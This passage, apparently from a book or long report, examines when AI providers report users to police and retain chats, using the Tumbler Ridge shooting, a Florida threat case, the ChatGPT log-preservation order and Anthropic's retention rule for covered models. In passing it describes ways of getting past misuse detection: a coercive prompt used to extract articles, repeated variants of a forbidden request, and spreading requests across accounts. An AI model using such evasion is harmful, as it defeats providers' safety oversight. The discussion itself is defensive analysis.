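In a referral, the company contacts the police first; in a request, the police ask the company for data. OpenAI and Anthropic have published standards for both, and the wording varies a good deal. Seek Your Sounds, a Canadian site, quotes OpenAI's February 2026 description of its threshold for referrals. OpenAI (2024) set out a separate standard for police requests. Anthropic's standards are in its help page on government requests and the privacy policy that took effect on September 10, 2026, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*.

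| Situation | Standard |
|---|---|
| OpenAI refers a user to the police | "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" |
| Police ask OpenAI for data | Valid legal process, or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury |
| Anthropic shares data under its privacy policy | A good-faith belief that sharing is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property |
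| Police ask Anthropic for data | Valid legal process, or an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death |

Anthropic's privacy policy is the loosest of the four, since it allows disclosure to protect property and does not require the harm to be imminent. An earlier version, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes, already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health and safety. But a user who had read only Anthropic's help page would probably expect the company to wait for a warrant unless someone was about to get hurt. That page covers government requests, so it does not strictly apply when Anthropic contacts the police without being asked.

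OpenAI's threshold requires a threat to be both credible and imminent. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they might do so soon. The man who wants to kill his landlord may be serious, but his threat may not be imminent if he has no weapon and has named no date.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026).

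About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Some of them wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a highly critical account by the law firm Edelson.

On February 10, 2026, eight months after the ban, the teenager killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured.

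OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. The provincial government says OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the attack, in a meeting that was already scheduled, and did not mention the account. A day later, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that mistaken reports can do harm and that too many referrals could cause distress, for example if officers arrived unannounced at a young person's home. This concern is serious, though it seems less persuasive after eight people have died. A visit from armed police can frighten a family badly, and it can go wrong if the person is in a mental health crisis.

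The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, and OpenAI found it only after the RCMP had published her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban removes a user from the account that reviewers know about, so if the user returns under another name, the provider has to detect them again without the history that made the first account alarming.

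Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. The reviewers may not have been able to see that planning in June 2025, because she had two accounts and eight more months before the attack. A report to the police might not have prevented the attack either, because they would have needed legal grounds to act and would have had to keep paying attention to her until the following February. But the police could have checked whether there were guns in the house, which OpenAI could not.

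The case shows a weakness in requiring a threat to be imminent. Since the attack was eight months away, OpenAI may have been right that nothing was about to happen. Such a requirement will tend to miss people who think about violence for a long time before they act, even if reviewers apply it perfectly.

OpenAI announced "immediate steps" on February 26, 2026. Under the flexible referral criteria it now uses, described earlier, reviewers can more easily report someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but also someone who is only angry.

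### The lawsuits and British Columbia's response

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April 2026, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reports. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In February, Eby had called for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies, which would replace the thresholds set by each company's staff.

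Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in the Northern District of California. In early September, school staff and students who witnessed the shooting filed 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). By September 18, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later, the province announced its own suit in California, alleging that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities about the chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

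Another suit in California concerns a stalker. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day. The chats named people he was targeting, and one was titled "Violence list expansion". Doe alleges that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous but did not warn those people or cut off his access (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

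Both sets of claims depend on what OpenAI saw. If it had been unable to read the chats, the plaintiffs could not argue that its staff had read a warning and kept quiet. Christakis and Swire's point about Meta, that a company that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself, applies here. A provider that loses such a case could respond by reporting more users or by reading fewer chats. The plaintiffs presumably want more reporting, but the law does not guarantee that result.

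### The woman who called Claude a diary

According to the arrest report in the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that she had a new gun and called the situation a "last chance".

Investigators wrote that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and passed them to a human review team because of their severity. The team then reported the messages to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident.

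On September 30, prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. She faces up to 15 years in prison for the offense, a second-degree felony, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Booking records listed a $10,000 bond. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for November 2.

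Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October, so the account of a flag, review and referral comes from the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) points out that this account broadly matches the process in Anthropic's public documents, but warns that the case does not show which of Anthropic's disclosure rules the team applied.

According to Sheriff Carmine Marceno, the woman later said she used AI like a "diary". If she meant that she was only venting her feelings, Anthropic reported someone who never intended to hurt anyone. But people also write real plans in diaries. The reviewers had messages in which she identified a specific target, stated her intent and, within a day, claimed to have a new gun. Most people who read those messages would probably have wanted somebody to check on her.

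To show that she committed a crime, prosecutors have to prove a "true threat", meaning a serious expression of an intent to commit violence, according to Pumphrey Law Firm's *Is It Illegal to Threaten a School Shooting in Florida?*. The law, as published by the Florida Senate, also covers only threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person".

That clause makes the assistant's privacy design relevant to the woman's guilt. Anthropic's staff may read flagged chats, so a prosecutor can argue that another person might have viewed her messages. Her lawyer can reply that she thought she was writing to a machine. If she had typed the same words into a model running offline on her own laptop, it would be much harder to argue that she had sent them to anyone.

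### Choosing which mistake to risk

In Tumbler Ridge, a company did not report someone who went on to kill. In Florida, a company may have reported someone who would never have hurt anybody, though no one can know what she would have done if the deputies had not come. More accurate detection would reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas changing the threshold for reporting reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

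A third case is easier to judge. In August 2026, police in Florida arrested a man after OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He had repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, along with threats to sexually assault her and her family, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The summary concludes that the report plausibly prevented harm. Almost any threshold for reporting would work in a case like this, because the victim was identifiable and the planning was repeated and detailed.

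In the hard cases, the material is alarming but shows no sign of an immediate attack. OpenAI's staff seem to have faced such a case in June 2025. One argument for reporting these cases is that the police can resolve uncertainty that a reviewer cannot. The reviewer sees only text, while an officer can look up earlier emergency calls, find out whether the person owns a gun and speak to a relative. On this view, a provider should not wait until it is sure, because it is the police's job to investigate.

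The main difficulty is that an investigation itself harms the person under investigation. Police may come to their door, question their employer or create a record that is hard to remove. Because dangerous users are so rare, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed, a provider that reports every uncertain case will mostly send the police to harmless people. Officers who receive hundreds of unfounded reports may also investigate the next one less carefully.

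Providers have milder options than reporting a user to the police. The assistant can urge the user to call a crisis line, a second reviewer can look at the case again after a week, or the company can restrict the account and keep monitoring it. Monitoring may sometimes be more useful than a ban, since a banned user can open another account. But it means the company keeps serving someone its reviewers consider potentially violent, which would be very hard to defend in court if that person then killed someone.

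### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures, but they include little about the police. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%.

These percentages are not error rates, because people who believe a ban was a mistake are more likely to appeal than people who know it was not, and some wrongly banned users never appeal. The bans also cover everything from weapons to using Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Still, the company later reverses tens of thousands of its enforcement decisions. Undoing an arrest is much harder than restoring an account after a successful appeal.

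Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the report doesn't count referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative. A referral like the one in Florida would therefore not appear in it. According to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article, the woman's chat was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

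Even a low referral rate could affect many people. If one in 10,000 of the accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026 had led to a referral, there would have been 1,140 referrals in six months. The real figure could be far lower or somewhat higher.

The outcomes of referrals matter even more than their number. Anyone judging a provider's threshold for reporting users would want to know how many referrals led to an arrest, how many led only to a conversation, and how many made things worse. News coverage cannot supply these figures, because reporters write about massacres and felony charges but seldom about an officer who visits a teenager and finds nothing. A provider could publish the totals every six months without naming anyone, though it would need the police to tell it what happened.

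### Different rules for teenagers

In his September 2025 statement on teenagers, Altman writes that three principles conflict: privacy, the freedom of adults to use ChatGPT as they like, and the protection of minors. He adds that not everyone will agree with how OpenAI resolves the conflict. OpenAI gives adults' privacy and freedom heavy weight but puts safety first for anyone under 18.

ChatGPT should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide, although by default it should not give instructions for suicide. It should decline the same request from a 16-year-old, because the ban on discussing suicide or self-harm with teenagers extends to creative writing. It should also refuse to flirt with teenagers.

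OpenAI said it would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who is thinking about suicide, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

These measures only work if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. It planned to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, apply the teenage rules when in doubt, and ask for identification in some cases or countries. Altman acknowledges that this is "a privacy compromise for adults". Everyone loses some privacy, because software has to analyze a 50-year-old's behavior to conclude that they are not 15.

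The system can also misjudge a user's age in either direction. An adult mistaken for a teenager may have to show a passport to continue working, even on something like a novel. If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, it applies the adult rules and the teenager's parents aren't notified.

The distress alerts for parents with linked accounts, described earlier, are a much gentler step than a police report. A parent can usually clear up a false alarm by talking to their child, and may be able to help within minutes if the alarm is real. The alerts are less useful if the teenager has a second, unlinked account, and they could do harm if the parent is causing the distress. For example, a girl who writes that she is afraid of her father may be in more danger after he receives an alert.

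### What US law requires

US companies have a firm legal duty to report only one of the harms discussed here, apparent child sexual abuse material. A provider that finds such material must report it to NCMEC, the US child-safety center, but does not have to look for it. De Mello Barreto explains that courts have upheld the law largely because it requires providers to report but not to search.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company chooses to search its users' files and reports an illegal image it finds, the search does not violate the Constitution. If the government ordered the search, the company could count as acting for the government, and the search might need a warrant. One federal appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because providers remain free not to search.

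Anthropic chooses to search what users upload to its own services, using hash matching and classifiers. It reported 5,005 pieces of content found this way to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. It also promises in its usage policy to report AI-generated abuse images and attempts to lure a minor into sexual activity.

No comparable federal duty covers a threat to shoot up a school. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally bars companies from looking at users' communications unless the users consent or the companies are protecting their own services. The act also lets a provider tell the police if the provider reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto concludes that AI companies may legally report urgent threats but have no clear obligation to do so. US law therefore largely left OpenAI's decision in June 2025 up to the company,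 unless a court decides otherwise in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

### Models for mandatory reporting

De Mello Barreto compares two ways to create such an obligation. Both address catastrophic misuse, but the arguments also apply to threats of violence.

One approach follows the law on child sexual abuse images, which requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to look for it. A version of this was in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of discovering them. The governor vetoed the bill.

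A duty to report users to a central body could help with people who move from one service to another. If OpenAI bans someone who is trying to design a virus, they can sign up for Claude the same day, and Anthropic won't know about the ban unless a central body warns it. But such warnings would also include people OpenAI had banned by mistake, so a novelist who was wrongly banned there could lose their accounts with every other provider.

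The other problem, De Mello Barreto notes, is that a provider which must report only what it discovers may prefer to discover less. It could encrypt the chats or move the model onto the user's device. Meta reports abuse images that it finds on public Facebook pages, but it cannot find them in WhatsApp messages that it cannot read. Eby's national threshold could have the same effect unless it came with a duty to monitor, and in the United States such a duty would raise Fourth Amendment problems.

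The second model comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. The law covered specific types of transactions, gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process, and was clearly connected to fighting crime. A similar AI law would require providers to keep records of certain high-risk activity and to hand them over only after the police had followed the proper procedure.

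This solves part of the first model's problem, because a company could not avoid the duty by keeping nothing. But it would be hard to reconcile with an assistant like Confer, whose operator has nothing readable to store, and a strict version could make sealed assistants illegal.

Two differences also weaken the comparison with banks. A bank can mechanically apply a $10,000 limit to payments, whatever the customer was thinking, but nobody can set a similar limit for how alarming a conversation is. A list of payments also usually reveals much less about a person than a year of conversations with an assistant about their marriage.

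US courts may give this last difference a lot of weight. Under an older rule, the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their constitutional protection for information that they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records. Since 2010 courts have made exceptions for emails and for the location history of mobile phones. De Mello Barreto draws three questions from the phone case, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018):

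- How deeply revealing is the information?
- How broad and comprehensive is it?
- Is its collection inescapable and automatic?

Conversations with an assistant score high on the first criterion, and increasingly on the second as more people use assistants. The third is the weakest argument for protection because people still choose to type a question, but it will get stronger if assistants become part of every phone and office program. De Mello Barreto therefore thinks a law requiring records of everything could be unconstitutional, while a narrow one might be upheld.

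### Does reporting stop people from asking for help?

A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may not tell an assistant about them if he expects a stranger to read the chat, and the risk of a police report gives him another reason to keep quiet. If he says nothing, the assistant cannot calm him down or suggest a therapist, and the provider gets no warning, so a policy of reporting users to prevent violence could cause some violence.

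The evidence that police reports deter users from speaking freely is mostly indirect. Ong (2026) notes that people use chatbots for emotional support, for relationship advice and to confide secrets, so many sensitive conversations could be lost. The Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests the same. But both also show people speaking freely to services that already monitor them. Fear of a report may not deter many users, or they may not know about the monitoring. According to Wilkins, the Florida woman apparently did not. If lack of awareness is the main reason, the deterrent effect will grow with each arrest that makes the news. Marceno's public warning that users are "never truly anonymous" will have reached people who only needed to talk as well as those planning violence.

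Providers should be able to measure whether reporting users to the police deters others from asking assistants about sensitive subjects. They could check whether questions about suicide, abuse or violent thoughts fell in the weeks after a widely reported arrest, compared with questions about cooking. A fall would give a rough idea of how many people had stopped asking, but it would not prove that they had gone without help, since some might have called a friend or switched to a private assistant.

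Therapists have faced a similar conflict for decades. In many US states they have a duty to act if a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and people still go to therapy. Altman's comparison of chats with medical and legal conversations is compatible with such a duty, since confidentiality in those professions also has exceptions. However, a therapist can explain the exceptions at the first session, while a provider explains them in a privacy policy that few people read. A therapist also usually knows the patient well enough to tell a fantasy from a plan, whereas a provider's reviewer may first encounter the user through a flagged message.

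When a conversation first turns to hurting someone, an assistant could tell the user that staff may read serious threats and may contact the police. The man with the frightening thoughts would then know what might get him reported, and could ask for help without saying it. But someone with a real plan would also know, and could switch to a model with no such reporting.

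## The court order that preserved deleted ChatGPT conversations

Once a provider keeps readable chats, others can demand them for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The court later made the company give millions of other conversations to a group of news publishers, who wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

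### Why the publishers wanted the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers followed, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The plaintiffs say OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats those articles to people who have not paid for them. OpenAI answers that the training is fair use, which under US copyright law allows some copying without permission, and that ordinary people do not use ChatGPT to read the news for free.

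The logs could help settle that disagreement. The publishers had obtained copied text by writing their own prompts, and OpenAI (2025) complained about their methods in a June court filing. One prompt included a threat to murder a kitten unless the model completed articles word for word. If such examples are unrepresentative, the obvious remedy is to look at what real users typed and how the models responded.

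The publishers also worried about chats that were being deleted. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, described a user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Wang's second *Order* (2025) quotes her asking, "I mean, isn’t that directly the problem?" If such users delete their chats more often than others do, a sample of the remaining chats will understate the copying.

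### What the order required

Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked instead whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without a court order.

On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from then on (*Order*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. At a hearing two weeks later, Wang stressed that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public (Bloomberg, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025).

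OpenAI objected that the publishers had no evidence that people who delete chats are more likely to be copying articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete data because they may be infringing copyright. Some users surely do, but people also delete chats about their health or marriage, and the order preserved those too.

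The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most use of the API. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as exempt, and Wang confirmed the Enterprise exemption at the May hearing. API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or replies to preserve.

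OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. When it last updated the page in October, OpenAI still held some user data from April to September because the publishers continued to demand it. It said that only a small legal and security team could open this data, which no longer included conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

### The 20 million conversations

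The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore included none of the deleted chats that the May order saved.

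In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers would see. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for passages that matched the publishers' articles and hand over only those chats. It would run classifiers on the rest and report what kinds of things people used ChatGPT for, without showing anyone the text.

In its December objection, OpenAI (2025) used the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. The remaining conversations, at least 19,998,800, would belong to people with no connection to the case.

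Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that chats containing copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defense. OpenAI was arguing that people use ChatGPT mostly for things unrelated to the news, and the chats without copied articles help show whether that is true.

She thought three safeguards protected users well enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with it.

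OpenAI criticized the second safeguard in particular. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private facts such as a medical history or a trading strategy. Such facts can also identify someone when combined. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. However, AOL had released its data to the public, while the publishers' lawyers and experts would work under court supervision.

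OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeals ruling that blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations because nobody had first separated out the irrelevant ones. Stein rejected the comparison and affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI, as the National Law Review (2026) reports, whereas people on a tapped phone line do not know anyone is recording them.

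Many users may not understand what they have agreed to. In a DuckDuckGo survey, 75% of respondents were unaware or unsure that law enforcement can subpoena their chats, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the result.

### Redactions, more logs and a request for sanctions

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The heavy redaction that protected users also removed most of the sample's value as evidence, much as adding enough noise to a safety flag makes it useless.

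In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chat logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they dated from before the company installed a filter to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these anonymous chats as "recently discovered". The two sides still had to negotiate the privacy protections.

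By July the publishers were asking the court to punish OpenAI. In their filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse the company of hiding that it could search the logs while telling the court that searching would require an expensive new system. They also say that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and, as a result, had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million. Wang had already said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

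These are one side's allegations. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). If the allegations are true, some users' chats disappeared as promised, but only because OpenAI disobeyed a judge. Users had no way to tell which of their deleted chats still existed.

In early November 2026, publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on the main question of fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

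### Why a chat is not like a talk with a lawyer

A legal privilege is a rule that lets someone keep certain communications out of court even when they are relevant. If a woman tells her lawyer that she hid money from her husband, his lawyers generally cannot make her or her lawyer repeat the conversation. Similar rules cover conversations with therapists and, in many places, doctors. The law protects these conversations so that people can speak openly.

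These privileges depend on a relationship with a particular kind of professional. An assistant is not a lawyer or a doctor, so the same confession typed into ChatGPT usually has no such protection. The Times, however, claimed reporters' privilege over its own staff's AI chats, and Wang denied OpenAI's request to see them. OpenAI complained that she never explained why its users' private information deserved less protection.

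Lawyers are already using chats as evidence. A Washington Post review found them in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). In one case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message in which he asked what his father meant by saying that a million-dollar settlement ought to make him happy. A partner at the teenager's law firm said the messages did not affect the outcome.

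In two rulings from February 2026, courts began to define when conversations with AI assistants are protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare material about his defense, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the material because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it, and he could not reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users wrote.

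In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman represented herself in an employment suit against a company, which sought records of her AI use. A magistrate judge in Michigan refused the request. The work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, and they generally lose that protection only by exposing the material to their opponent. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom the woman had revealed her plans.

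The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who were not involved. Neither decision would help someone who asks an assistant about an affair and gets divorced two years later. Rakoff's point about the privacy policy would not apply to a sealed assistant, but the assistant would still not be a lawyer.

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Altman suggested that society may need a broader solution, something like an "AI privilege" for chats with assistants. The case for it is the same as for older professional privileges, since people already ask assistants the questions they would ask a professional, and some cannot afford one.

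But unlike a lawyer, an assistant's provider has no license to lose and owes the user no duty of loyalty. A privilege could also protect the provider. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting need the attacker's chats to show what OpenAI knew, and a broad privilege might keep those chats out of court. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by copying the exception for clients who seek a lawyer's help with a future crime. Even then, a privilege would restrict only what courts can obtain, and OpenAI could continue to scan and review chats.

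### Promises and technical limits

OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. The order fell under that exception, so OpenAI did not strictly break its promise, but users who had relied on it did not get the deletion they expected. A court order can override a company's promise not to keep or read users' data.

Willison expected the order to put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because paying API customers could switch to a provider that could still keep its promises about data retention. But any provider that stores chats can be sued too. Anthropic, for example, agreed to produce five million records of prompts and replies when music publishers sued it.

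The outcome is different if the provider has nothing readable, as the exemption for zero data retention (ZDR) customers showed. Confer could give a litigant only the billing records and encrypted files it could give the police. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI on similar grounds, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place.

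Many users want their old chats, and a provider needs records to investigate fraud it discovers a week after the fact. But the provider cannot guarantee that the records will be used only for those purposes. If it keeps deleted chats for 30 days to catch abuse, a litigant can ask a judge on day 29 to order the provider to preserve them.

Thieves can also take stored data, sometimes without breaking into the provider itself. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze visits to its API website. OpenAI said the stolen records included some API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, which could help someone write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. They did not include API requests, passwords or payment details, and they could not have included chats because Mixpanel did not have any.

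Storing nothing does not protect the copy on a user's phone, which is where police find many of the chats they use. It also may not prevent a court from ordering a provider to start keeping records. The May 2025 order already covered future conversations, although OpenAI's systems would have recorded them anyway. In 2007 a California court went further and ordered TorrentSpy, a site for finding downloads, to save visitor data that its servers held only briefly in working memory. TorrentSpy responded by blocking American users. A judge might apply the same reasoning to ZDR prompts, which also pass through a provider's memory in readable form.

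A sealed assistant would be harder to convert to logging, because the operator would have to install new software that copied the chats. Remote attestation could reveal the change, but, as with the phone agents that worry Green, it could not stop a government that ordered the change openly. Users would then have to accept the logging or leave. The new software could record only what they typed after it was installed, plus any old chats that their devices unlocked for it.

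## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

The preservation order against OpenAI did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had stored none of their prompts or replies. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use them, organizations had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the models' replies for 30 days so that it could look for misuse spread over many requests.

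The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary Claude accounts, since Anthropic already stored their chats. It affected organizations that had obtained zero data retention (ZDR), often because they handle other people's confidential information.

### What the rule requires

Anthropic applies the rule to "covered models", which *Covered Models* defines as models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. By November 9, 2026, the list had grown to six: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Each Fable model is the same underlying model as the Mythos model with the same number, but has extra safeguards and is available to all customers. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

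The rule also applies to customers who buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although data retained on Amazon's and Google's own AI platforms stays in those companies' clouds. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, points out that the rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements that customers had already negotiated. Customers could keep ZDR for older models, so a hospital, for example, could write software with Fable 5 in one workspace and summarize patient records with an older model in another.

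Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises several safeguards for the stored data:

- By default, no Anthropic employee can read it.
- If an automated system flags a conversation, for example, one of a small set of approved reviewers can open it.
- A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the entries.
- Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

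Anthropic also says it will not train models on this data or use it for anything except safety. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of who has opened their data.

These protections are fairly strong against a curious employee, but they do less to reduce the risks of keeping a readable copy at all. A court could order Anthropic to preserve the data, as one did with OpenAI's deleted chats. Anthropic can also keep flagged text for up to two years, so a classifier's mistake could extend storage from one month to 24.

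### Why one request may not be enough

Suppose that on Monday someone asks an assistant about a weakness in a company's software. On Thursday, in a new conversation, they ask which intrusions the company's security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but the two together are a little more worrying. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave a similar example in August 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic agree on the basic problem.

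Anthropic also mentions people who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A classifier that processes only the successful version cannot take the earlier failures into account.

The problem is smaller within a single conversation. The model needs the earlier messages to answer, so a classifier can read them at the same time, even under zero data retention (ZDR). But ZDR hides patterns that stretch over several conversations, days or accounts.

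A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, the same rate as in the earlier example of a billion users. Suppose also that an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request. By Bayes' rule, each such request then doubles the odds that the sender is an attacker:

odds after n requests = (1 / 1,000,000) × 2ⁿ

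One request raises the odds to two in a million, which is far too low to justify an investigation. Twenty independent requests multiply the odds by 1,048,576 and make them about even.

| Requests examined together | Chance of an attacker if all are independent | Chance if they come in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 4 in a million |
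| 20 | About 1 in 2 | 16 in a million |
| 30 | 99.9% | 64 in a million |

The last column covers requests that are not independent. Someone testing a bank's network may ask five related questions in an afternoon, and once the first has revealed the project, the other four add little evidence. In this column they count for nothing, so 20 requests amount to four pieces of evidence. A detector that treated all 20 as independent would overstate the chance of an attack by a factor of about 32,000.

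Honest security testers also make attackers harder to identify. Suppose that for every attacker there are 1,000 testers who send exactly the same kinds of requests. The first 20 requests may be enough to distinguish this group from the cooks and novelists, but even after 2,000 requests, the chance that a given member of the group is the attacker is still only about one in 1,000.

Shared accounts weaken the evidence too. If 500 employees use the same API key, 20 suspicious requests may come from 20 people who each had an innocent reason. An attacker can also spread 20 requests over 20 accounts, so that each account sends only one. The provider can combine the evidence only if it works out that the same attacker controls the accounts.

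### Keeping the text instead of a score

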